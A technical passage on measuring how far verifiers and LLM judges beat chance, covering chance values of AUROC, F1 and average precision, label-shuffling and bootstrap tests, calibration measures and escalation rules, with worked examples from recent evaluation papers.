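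The results for A-VERT show how large the effect can be. Aguirre and colleagues report precision, recall (another name for TPR) and balanced accuracy for 11 scoring models, and these figures imply that about 82% of the responses were right. A program that accepted every response would then have an F1 of about 0.90, higher than seven of the 11 models. Those seven have a lower F1 because they reject too many right responses, but they still separate right responses from wrong ones well above chance, with balanced accuracies between 0.74 and 0.85.

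Van de Bijl and colleagues found similar cases outside language models. On a dataset of 303 heart patients, 139 of whom are labeled as having disease, predicting disease for everyone gives an F1 of 0.629. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier, both with default settings, scored lower.

### Average precision and picking one answer

Average precision is calculated by sorting the responses from highest to lowest score, taking the precision among the responses down to each correct one, and averaging these values. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding smooth transitions between film shots, uses prevalence as the baseline and confirms it by simulation. With 10,000 randomly scored candidates, average precision was 0.2 at a prevalence of 0.2 and 0.8 at a prevalence of 0.8.

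In small datasets the chance value is higher than the prevalence. With one right and one wrong response in random order, average precision is 1 if the right one comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so the chance value is 0.75 at a prevalence of 0.5. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact value. For a full ranking of N responses, m of them right, their formula reduces to

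(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H(N) × (N − m)/(N(N − 1)),

where H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Ten right responses among 20 give about 0.57. With 160 among 200 the result is 0.805, so prevalence is close enough. The correction matters most when someone computes average precision separately for each question, with a handful of responses each, and then averages over questions.

When a verifier must choose among k candidate answers and exactly one is right, the chance value is 1/k. This gives 0.5 for a choice between two answers and 0.1 for a choice among ten. If r of the k candidates are right, the chance value is r/k.

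It is easy to confuse the chance value of a model's exam score, which is 1/k for questions with k options, with the chance value of a verifier's accuracy in grading the responses. On a ten-option exam, a model that guesses is right 10% of the time, so the prevalence of correct responses is 0.1. A verifier with no information can then be 90% accurate by rejecting every response.

### The margin of pure noise

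Random scores give an average margin above 0, because two random scores are rarely equal and the margin is the absolute difference between them.

Suppose each group has one reference answer and the scoring model gives each an independent random score, uniform between 0 and 1. Let r be the smaller score divided by the larger. For two independent uniform scores, r is itself uniform between 0 and 1, and the margin is (1 − r)/(1 + r). Its average is the area under that curve from r = 0 to r = 1:

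mean margin = 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.39.

The corresponding mean winning share is ln 2, or about 0.69. One third of these noise verdicts have a margin above 0.5, and one in nine has a margin above 0.8. A verifier whose margins average 0.4 may therefore provide no information.

Unequal group sizes can also change the chance value of accuracy. On a ten-option question, A-VERT compares the score of the one correct option with the highest score among the nine wrong ones. If all ten scores are independent noise, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the verifier picks the correct group 10% of the time. This happens whether the response is right or wrong, so TPR and FPR are both 0.1, J is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy depends on the share of responses that are right. It is 0.26 if 80% are right and 0.82 if 10% are.

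Under the same assumptions, the rejections have a mean margin of 0.39 and the acceptances only 0.06. The highest of nine random scores is usually close to 1, so a single score can beat it only narrowly. If 10% of the responses are right, most correct verdicts are rejections of wrong responses, while half of the mistakes are acceptances. The correct verdicts then have a mean margin of 0.38 and the incorrect ones 0.22, even though the scores are random. Comparing acceptances only with acceptances, and rejections only with rejections, removes this difference. The four-way box plot in the A-VERT study allows this comparison.

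All of these figures assume that the scores are independent of correctness and, within each response, of one another. Real scores seldom meet the second condition. Several phrasings of the same option tend to get similar scores, so ten options with five phrasings each are not 50 independent draws. A long response on the right topic may also score high against every reference, which moves the margins toward 0. The margins also depend on the range of the scores. If independent scores are uniform between 0.7 and 1.0, as with an embedding model that uses only the top of its scale, the mean noise margin is about 0.06. The value 0.39 shows that the chance average should not be assumed to be 0, but each scoring model needs its own baseline.

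### Shuffling the labels

When a formula does not fit, a researcher can measure the chance value directly by keeping the verifier's scores fixed, shuffling the labels "right" and "wrong" among the responses, recomputing the measure, and repeating this many times. Shuffling removes any connection between score and correctness but keeps the prevalence, the ties and the distribution of scores. The average of the recomputed values is the chance value, and their spread shows how far a result can differ from it by luck.

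The five responses from the first section, with their AUROC of 0.83, make a small example. There are only ten ways to assign three "right" labels to five scores, so no random sampling is necessary:

| AUROC | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of assignments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.50, as expected. Two of the ten assignments reach 0.83 or higher, so a verifier with no information would do at least this well one time in five. With larger datasets, researchers use a random sample of shuffles and estimate this probability as (h + 1)/(s + 1), where s is the number of shuffles and h is the number that match or beat the real result. The smallest possible estimate is therefore 1/(s + 1), which is about 0.03 for 30 shuffles and just under 0.001 for 1,000.

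A label-shuffling test accounts only for the steps it repeats after each shuffle. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, checks every AUROC above 0.85 by shuffling the test labels 30 times and reporting the mean AUROC. It treats a mean near 0.50 as confirmation that the result does not come from class imbalance. But the mean will be near 0.50 for any fixed set of scores, so this check can reveal little more than a programming mistake. *PARALLAX* also compares each detector with a classifier that uses only an embedding of the text. On two datasets, the text classifier did better than the detector. Shuffling would not have revealed this problem, because cues in the wording create a real association between scores and labels.

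A stricter version is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the verifier. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does this for probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. The probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 across all layers of the models. When the researchers kept only the best layer for each of four models and four styles of writing, the mean was about 0.56 and the highest value was 0.622.

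The chance value for a best-layer AUROC is 0.56 because taking the maximum of many noisy results raises the average, even though the shuffled labels were no easier to predict at the best layer. With real labels, the probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770, above the highest shuffled result. Choosing the best prompt, cutoff or scoring model on the test data also raises the chance value, so the shuffled runs have to repeat that choice too.

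### Choosing a direction for each problem

Choosing the better score direction after seeing the labels also raises the chance value, from 0.50 to 0.73 in the five-response example. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (Chi, 2026), a poster paper at an ICML workshop on AI for mathematics, shows the effect of making this choice separately for each problem.

Chi tested whether simple statistics from a model's output can distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. One of them is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. In one of Chi's examples, a wrong solution had lower entropy than a right one. A model was asked how many primes to expect in 720 rolls of a die. A solution with the right answer, 360, had an entropy of 0.012, while two wrong solutions had entropies of 0.008 and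 0.341.

For the main tests, Chi collected 64 solutions per problem from each of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only problems with at least two right and two wrong solutions could be used, which left 62 of 140 hard problems for Qwen and 64 of 140 for Llama. Chi took the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each problem, then the median over problems. With the labels shuffled a thousand times per problem, this procedure gave a chance value of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama.

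Chi also learned a single direction from some of the problems and applied it to the others:

| Score | Qwen, better direction per problem | Qwen, one direction | Llama, better direction per problem | Llama, one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy at the final token | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.747 | 0.481 |
| Entropy at the first token | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| Mean entropy | 0.655 | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.479 |
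| Path signature (shape of the entropy curve) | 0.602 | 0.595 | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| Chance value | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Final-token entropy looks like one of the best scores in the columns that allow a different direction for each problem, but it is slightly below chance with a single direction for all problems. Choosing a direction for each problem requires labels, which someone using a verifier on new problems does not have, so only the single-direction columns describe practical use. The path signature loses much less with a single direction, but Chi computes it by comparing each solution with the other right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so it needs labeled solutions to every new problem.

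*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* gives the excess over the shuffled-label value as roughly 0.05 to 0.15 in its text but 0.00 to 0.17 in its conference abstract. The abstract agrees better with the table of results, where the smallest excess is 0.602 − 0.60 and the largest is 0.747 − 0.58.

The appendix also lists a "flip rate" of 93.8% for final-token entropy on Llama. If this is the share of problems on which reversing the score gave the higher AUROC, then reversing it on every problem would have been the better choice for nearly all of them, and an AUROC of 0.481 with a single direction would be surprising. The drop to chance is therefore less certain than the rise in the chance value, which follows from the procedure.

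A third discrepancy concerns pooling, or computing one AUROC over the solutions to all problems together. Chi writes that pooling lets a score benefit from differences in difficulty between problems, which should raise AUROC. But the paper's pooled values are lower than its within-problem values. The AUROC of final-token entropy falls from 0.720 to 0.536 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.571 for Llama. Some of this fall may come from a difference in chance values instead of from pooling. The within-problem values use a direction chosen separately for each problem, so their chance value is near 0.6, while a pooled AUROC with one direction has a chance value of 0.5.

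### How far chance results vary

A chance value is an average, and a single run can land well above or below it. For AUROC the spread has a formula, because AUROC is a rescaled version of a much older statistic. As *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) notes, it equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of right-wrong pairs. With R right and W wrong responses, no ties and no information in the scores, its standard deviation is

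√((R + W + 1)/(12RW)).

With ten right and ten wrong responses, the standard deviation of the AUROC at chance is √(21/1,200), or about 0.13. Roughly 95% of chance results fall between 0.24 and 0.76, so an AUROC of 0.70 on 20 responses is weak evidence that a verifier works. The last column shows the average chance AUROC when someone picks the better direction after seeing the labels.

| Right responses | Wrong responses | Standard deviation at chance | Average with the better direction |
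| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 195 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 188 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 160 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Adding more responses to the larger class soon stops reducing the effect of chance, because the size of the smaller class sets the limit. Five right and 195 wrong responses are as affected by chance as ten of each. The same limit explains Chi's chance values. An even split of 64 solutions would give about 0.56, but hard problems have few right solutions, and six to nine right ones out of 64 give 0.58 to 0.60.

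*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) had the same limit when it compared four ways of detecting false answers from small language models. Each model answered 200 trivia questions, but Llama-3.2-3B got only 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B only 5. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. A simple baseline based on word sequences had the highest AUROC for Llama (0.836), and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had the highest for Qwen (0.892). The paper concludes that neither winner is statistically distinguishable from the runners-up. Semantic entropy on Qwen is about three chance standard deviations above 0.5, so it probably carries information, but five right answers are too few to tell whether it is better than a method that scored 0.856.

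Random labeling errors do not change the chance value. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty* shows that in a balanced dataset, mislabeling a random share e of the responses shifts AUROC by about e × |2 × AUROC − 1| on average. At an AUROC of 0.5, the shift is 0. At 0.83, mislabeling 5% of responses lowers AUROC by about 0.03, so noisy labels make a good verifier look closer to chance. Systematic labeling errors can shift AUROC more, and in either direction.

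### Resampling whole questions

The formula for the standard deviation assumes that responses are independent, which is wrong when a dataset contains many responses to the same question. Suppose a verifier favors long responses, and the correct responses to one question happen to be long. All 64 responses to that question then make the verifier look good for the same accidental reason, and the next question may have the opposite effect.

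*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how results can be related when a test asks several questions about one passage, or the same question in many languages. It recommends the clustered standard error, which adjusts for how similar the results within a group are. The adjustment counts each group as one observation if its results are identical, and has no effect if they are unrelated.

Correlation within groups can greatly reduce a dataset's precision. If each group has g results and any two results in the same group have a correlation of c, the variance of an average is 1 + (g − 1)c times what it would be if all the results were independent. Chi's 62 hard problems with 64 solutions each make 3,968 responses. With a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 7.3, so the dataset is about as precise as 540 independent responses.

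The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is convenient for AUROC and J. A researcher with 62 questions draws 62 questions at random with replacement, keeps every response to each one, computes the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single responses instead would treat repeated attempts at one question as independent evidence and usually make the interval too narrow. Chi resampled whole problems 10,000 times.

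The right unit to resample is sometimes larger than a question. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compares results on 154 test items from 24 source tables. It resamples the tables because items from the same table share whatever makes that table easy or hard. If a verifier's dataset includes five paraphrases of each question, the five paraphrases likewise form one unit.

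A bootstrap sample can include the same question more than once, and each copy must be counted. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives each copy a new identifier so that the software does not merge them. The study uses 20 test items with 84 generations each, or 1,680 outputs. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the gap to a few unstable samples and keeps 0.025 as its main result, noting that 99.5% of the samples agreed on the direction of the effect. The strength of the evidence is still arguably unsettled, because the study has only 20 items.

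More responses per question do not make up for having too few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors also become unreliable in small evaluations, because they depend on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent groups. It compares them with a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. For a fixed labeling budget, 200 questions with five responses each will usually give a more precise estimate of how a verifier compares with chance than 20 questions with 50 each, if most questions have both right and wrong responses.

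## Checking whether high confidence goes with correct verdicts

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it gives 1,000 verdicts a confidence of 0.8, about 800 of them should be correct. AUROC measures separation, which is how consistently right responses score above wrong ones. A verifier can have either property without the other.

Suppose a verifier gives each of 200 responses a probability of being right. It gives 0.9 to 100 of them, of which 90 are right, and 0.3 to the other 100, of which 30 are right. The verifier is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Halving every score keeps the order the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.81, but the verifier is no longer calibrated, because the responses that now score 0.45 are still right 90% of the time.

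A second verifier gives all 200 responses a score of 0.6, which is the fraction that are correct. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are tied. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that always outputs the base rate as their example of one that is calibrated but uninformative.

A constant can also appear very accurate on real data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, compares ways of estimating what share of ratings are 7 or higher. Counting the judges' raw scores of 7 or higher gave a median error of 24 percentage points, while a constant that used no judge scores had a median error of 0. An accurate average is therefore no evidence that a verifier can tell one response from another.

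Margins must be converted to winning shares before their calibration can be checked. A margin of 0.6 means a winning share of 80%, so it is calibrated if 80% of verdicts with that margin are correct.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the scores into bins, take the difference between the mean score and the share of right responses in each bin, and weight each difference by the bin's size. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, use 15 bins of equal width:

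ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |mean score in bin b − share right in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b and N is the total.

The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the stated probability that a response is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Always stating a probability of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a share p of the responses are right, always stating p gives a squared error of (1 − p)² on the right ones and p² on the wrong ones, which averages to p(1 − p). This is 0.24 when 60% of the responses are right and 0.09 when 90% are.

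For the 200 responses above:

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 and 0.15 (halved) | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 for every response | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for every response | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and separation. Always predicting the base rate gives a score of 0.24, and the original verifier's separation lowers this by 0.09, to 0.15. Halving the verifier's scores keeps the separation but adds a miscalibration penalty of 0.11. The resulting Brier score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

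Kiyani and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-Chat score solutions to math problems from 0 to 1. On the easiest of their three sets, 92.2% of the solutions were right, so always giving that set's base rate as the score would yield a Brier score of 0.072. DeepSeek-Chat's Brier score was worse, at 0.089, even though its AUROC was 0.88. On both harder sets, it did better than always giving the base rate.

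The gap is wider in the study by Yeom and colleagues. They asked ten open-weight models whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of the word "True" as the score. On three benchmarks, the mean AUROCs were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.82, while the mean Brier scores were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.29. All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would get, although the models' probabilities clearly carry information about correctness.

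Calibration can also change with the language of the instruction that asks for the judgment. Yeom and colleagues translated only this instruction and kept each answer fixed. Mean ECE differed by up to 0.04 between languages, and mean AUROC by at most 0.02. Individual scores changed much more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 under English or French instructions and below 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones.

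ECE is above 0 even for a perfectly calibrated verifier, because the share of correct responses in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of ten responses that each have an 80% chance of being correct, the observed share differs from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average. The Brier score has two versions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds up the squared errors for every possible label, which doubles the score when there are two labels, so a constant 0.5 scores 0.5. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. On 200 general responses judged without a reference answer, it scored 0.821 on this version. Its verdicts on these responses matched the labels only 53.5% of the time at a mean confidence of 0.91, so it was not calibrated. Its confidence was also uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.498 for telling its errors from its correct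 verdicts, about the same as chance.

### How much overlap a gap in average scores can hide

Researchers often report the average scores of right and wrong responses separately. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages for a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. A solution's score is the average of its step scores. The data contain 105,840 samples, which come from 210 questions, each answered three times under each of 168 combinations of model and search settings.

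| | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The mean confidence scores for right and wrong answers are 0.29 apart, but AUROC is 0.81, so a wrong answer outscores a right one in about one pair in five, counting ties as half. The two groups overlap because scores for wrong answers vary widely, about as much as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. A wrong answer one standard deviation above the mean for wrong answers scores 0.89, slightly more than the average right answer.

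Huang and colleagues call the score reliable for ranking and selection. The AUROC supports this for the dataset as a whole, but it also compares answers to different questions, which is a different task from choosing among answers to one question. The two means also don't show whether the score is calibrated. Checking that would require the share of right answers among those that scored about 0.9.

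### When nearly every confidence is at the ceiling

Language models asked to state their confidence often give almost the same high number every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models and asked each for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. The models were rating their own answers, but a judge that states its confidence can have the same problem.

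AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli attributes this modest separation to how few answers fell below the confidence ceiling, since answers with the same confidence tie. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it gives 8% of its answers a low confidence and all the others 95%. Even if every low-confidence answer were wrong, they would make up only a fifth of the wrong answers. The other wrong answers would tie with the right ones, and AUROC would be 0.60.

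Rescaling can fix the calibration of confidence scores. If 60% of the answers given 95% confidence are correct, replacing 95% with 60% removes the gap between confidence and accuracy. But rescaling cannot separate answers that had the same score. Changing how the prompt asks for confidence doesn't always help either. When Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal categories instead of a number, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 59–76% for models under the numeric prompt.

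A model may still contain information about whether its answers are correct, even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to express this information in its confidence scores. Before training, 97.7% of the scores were at the ceiling and AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were right. The planned experiment left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. In an exploratory run with all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control with shuffled targets.

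The retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77.1%. Relabeling the two values as 22% and 77% would cut ECE from about 0.18 to almost 0 and the Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.17, without changing AUROC. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.7%.

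A reliability plot makes a ceiling in the scores easy to see. It groups responses by score and shows the share of correct responses in each group, which should lie on the diagonal. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) includes these plots for Qwen3-8B before and after the model was trained to compare two solutions, explain its judgment and rate each solution from 0 to 10. Before training, the model rated nearly everything 10, and accuracy was about 50% at every rating. A verifier that always gives full confidence and is right half the time has a Brier score of 0.50, twice the score it would get by always giving 0.5. After training, the ratings were more spread out and accuracy followed the diagonal much more closely.

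The match may never be exact because of the formula for the training reward. Garg and colleagues convert a rating v to a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For a solution with an 80% chance of being right, the rating with the highest expected reward is 8.75 instead of 8. For any chance above 90%, it is 10. A verifier that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would therefore still give somewhat too extreme ratings at both ends of the scale.

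### Setting aside doubtful verdicts

If errors are concentrated among low-confidence verdicts, discarding those verdicts leaves a set with a lower error rate. An evaluator can measure the reduction by sorting labeled verdicts by confidence, dropping the lowest, and computing the error rate of those that remain. Repeating this at several cutoffs gives a curve of error against coverage, the share of verdicts kept. The baseline is dropping verdicts at random, which leaves the error rate unchanged on average.

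Suppose a verifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts:

| Verdicts kept | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate | Error rate with random dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 900 | 90% | 65 | 7.2% | 10% |
| 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% | 10% |
| 600 | 60% | 20 | 3.3% | 10% |

Suppose a verifier gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong. If the 200 least confident verdicts include 60 of the errors, dropping them halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. Dropping 200 at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%. If every wrong verdict had lower confidence than every correct one, dropping the 100 least confident would remove all the errors. If most verdicts are tied at the maximum score, the error rate can fall only while there are lower-scored verdicts left to drop. After that, the choice among tied verdicts is random, so dropping more doesn't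 lower the error rate on average.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number. The chance value of AURC is the overall error rate, so AURCs from models with different error rates are hard to compare directly. In Cacioli's fine-tuning experiment, AURC improved from 0.377 to 0.309 while its chance value rose from 0.428 to 0.503, so the gain over chance grew from 0.05 to 0.19.

A box plot led Aguirre and colleagues to suggest discarding A-VERT verdicts with low margins. The plot does not show how much discarding a given share of verdicts would lower the error rate, but their human labels could be used to measure this. The published precision and recall imply that the best reranker made roughly 390 errors in 16,380 verdicts. Discarding a random tenth of the verdicts would remove about 39 of these errors, so the margin is useful only if discarding the tenth with the lowest margins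 removes clearly more.

Li and colleagues measured the gain for JEV on pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the better one. They fixed a confidence threshold of 0.9 in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs. The 31.5% of pairs below the threshold contained 85% of JEV's errors. The error rate was about 2% among the pairs above it, compared with 9% overall.

Discarding verdicts can distort a benchmark result even when it lowers the verifier's error rate. Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 responses are right, and a researcher discards 200 responses, 100 of them wrong. Of the 800 that remain, 700 are right, so the model's accuracy appears to be 87.5% instead of 80%. Researchers who discard verdicts should report coverage separately for right and wrong responses, or have someone check the doubtful ones.

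### Accepting, rejecting or escalating

A system can also send doubtful responses to a slower, more reliable check. Kiyani and colleagues study a rule with two thresholds on the faster verifier's score. The system accepts responses that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the slower check on the rest. They prove that a rule of this form is optimal when the faster verifier's score is calibrated.

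The thresholds depend on the losses assigned to checking and to each kind of error. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong response has a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one has a loss of 5. For a response with a calibrated score of w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Accepting is therefore better than checking when w is above 0.9, and rejecting is better when w is below 0.2. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier would not reduce the number of strong checks if it gave every response 0.6, because every score would fall between the two thresholds.

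Real scores are seldom calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results of the strong check come in. It sometimes runs the strong check on responses that it would otherwise accept or reject, because it would never learn about its mistakes there without doing so. They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles that a language model filled in one digit at a time:

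| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

The error targets limit the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked and the share of right responses that it rejects unchecked. The share of accepted responses that are wrong can still be high, because it also depends on how common wrong responses are. If 900 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and the system accepts 45 of them (5%) and 90 of the 100 right ones, then a third of the 135 accepted responses are wrong.

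*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. Its judge marks answers to factual questions as right or wrong. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again, and if its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict. With a 20% error limit, the largest judge settled about 45% of one trivia benchmark without searching.

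Badshah and colleagues use labeled examples to set the thresholds, and require an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below the limit. This is much stricter than using the observed rate. With zero errors in 50 accepted verdicts, for instance, the observed rate is 0%, but the 95% upper bound is about 5.8%. The guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs of thresholds on the same examples weakens it, so they also report a version that corrects for the search.

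Taking confidence scores at face value, without checking them against labels, can fail completely. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests a rule that accepts GPT-4's judgments when their confidence is at least 0.85, aiming for 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, the rule missed that target in every run.

A confidence threshold that works on one kind of task may not work on another. Li and colleagues passed JEV's doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's own accuracy, they didn't have to escalate any pairs from a set of ordinary preference comparisons, but they had to escalate 90% of the pairs from a benchmark of difficult reasoning, math and coding questions. With a different strong model, a threshold chosen on 96 mixed pairs, only 32 of them from the difficult benchmark, lowered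 accuracy on that benchmark by 4.8 points.

Escalation also needs a random baseline, because a stronger model improves the results whichever cases it receives. Over 4,850 judgments, JEV combined with GPT-6 at a threshold of 0.9 was right 90.2% of the time. Sending random cases to GPT-6 at the same total cost gave 89.0%, so choosing cases by JEV's confidence added 1.2 points.

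## Comparing verifiers that have different chance values

A verifier that picks the better of two answers 60% of the time is as far above chance, relatively, as one that picks the best of four answers 40% of the time. Guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. To put both on one scale, subtract the chance value and divide by the distance from chance to a perfect score:

rescaled score = (score − chance)/(perfect − chance).

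The pair score becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, and the best-of-four score becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. A rescaled score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect verifier and negative below chance. Rescaling balanced accuracy in this way gives J, and rescaling AUROC gives 2 × AUROC − 1.

A rescaled score of 0.20 is what a verifier would get if it reliably answered 20% of the questions correctly and chose at random on the rest. Real verifiers usually have partial information about many questions instead, so the same verifier may get different rescaled scores on pairs and on sets of four.

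Rescaling also increases the sampling error. With 500 questions, both raw scores have a 95% interval of about ±4.3 percentage points. After rescaling, the interval is ±0.09 for the pair test and ±0.06 for the best-of-four test, so the test with the lower chance value is more precise for the same number of questions.

Different measures can disagree even after rescaling. The verifier from the 200-response example, where 80% of responses are right, gets these results:

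| Measure | Score | Chance value | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.89 (accepting everything) | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 (accepting everything) | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

On 100 right and 100 wrong responses, the same verifier would have a rescaled accuracy of 0.70 instead of 0.40. Rescaled accuracy and F1 can therefore be compared only between datasets with the same prevalence.

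### From pairs to sets of four in RewardBench 2

RewardBench tests reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. The original version shows a reward model two responses and checks whether it scores the better one higher. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) switched to one right response and three wrong ones for most of the test. They report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

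The change of format would lower scores even if the new responses were no harder to judge. The size of the effect depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed:

| Accuracy on pairs | Best of four, if the model knows or guesses | Best of four, if the odds are the same on every question | Lowest possible best of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 92.5% | 86% | 85% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% | 70% |
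| 85% | 77.5% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 70% | 57% | 40% |

The second column keeps the rescaled score constant. The third column extends the Bradley–Terry model, which Malik and colleagues use to train reward models, from two responses to four. If the odds of the right response beating a wrong one are w to 1, it wins w/(w + 1) of pairs and w/(w + 3) of sets of four. The last column assumes that the model never scores more than one wrong response above the right one on the same question. A right response that loses to each of three wrong ones 5% of the time can then lose 15% of the sets.

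The best models score about 77% on RewardBench 2. A leading model that scores 75% after losing 20 points started at 95%. For that model, the format can explain at most 10 points, so at least half of the drop must have another cause. For a model that started at 85%, the format could explain none, some or all of the drop. Dividing the average drop of 20 points between the format and other causes therefore requires each model's results.

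Other possible causes include the source of the prompts and the Ties domain. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, whereas the original test reused prompts from existing benchmarks. Ties, one of the six domains, has several right answers per question and its own scoring rule. It counts for a sixth of the final score, so 25% is not exactly the chance value of the overall average.

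Malik and colleagues also test language models as judges, asking them either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one separately. Ratings often tie, so a right response that shares first place with one, two or three others earns 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 points, which keeps the chance value at 25%. The published score for each judge is the better of its two results, which gives judges a small advantage over reward models, since those were tested with only one method.

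### What A-VERT's published results imply

Aguirre and colleagues published the precision, recall and balanced accuracy of each scoring model on the A-VERT data. These figures imply the prevalence of about 82% used earlier, and they also give each model's J and FPR. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and FPR is recall minus J. The weakest embedding model, gte-modernbert-base, has a balanced accuracy of 0.742 and a recall of 0.629, so its J is 0.484 and its FPR is 0.145.

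Precision then gives the prevalence p, because

p/(1 − p) = (precision × FPR)/((1 − precision) × TPR).

For gte-modernbert-base, with a precision of 0.953, the right-hand side is about 4.7, so about 82% of responses were correct. The other ten models give values between 82% and 83%. This close agreement suggests that the derivation is sound.

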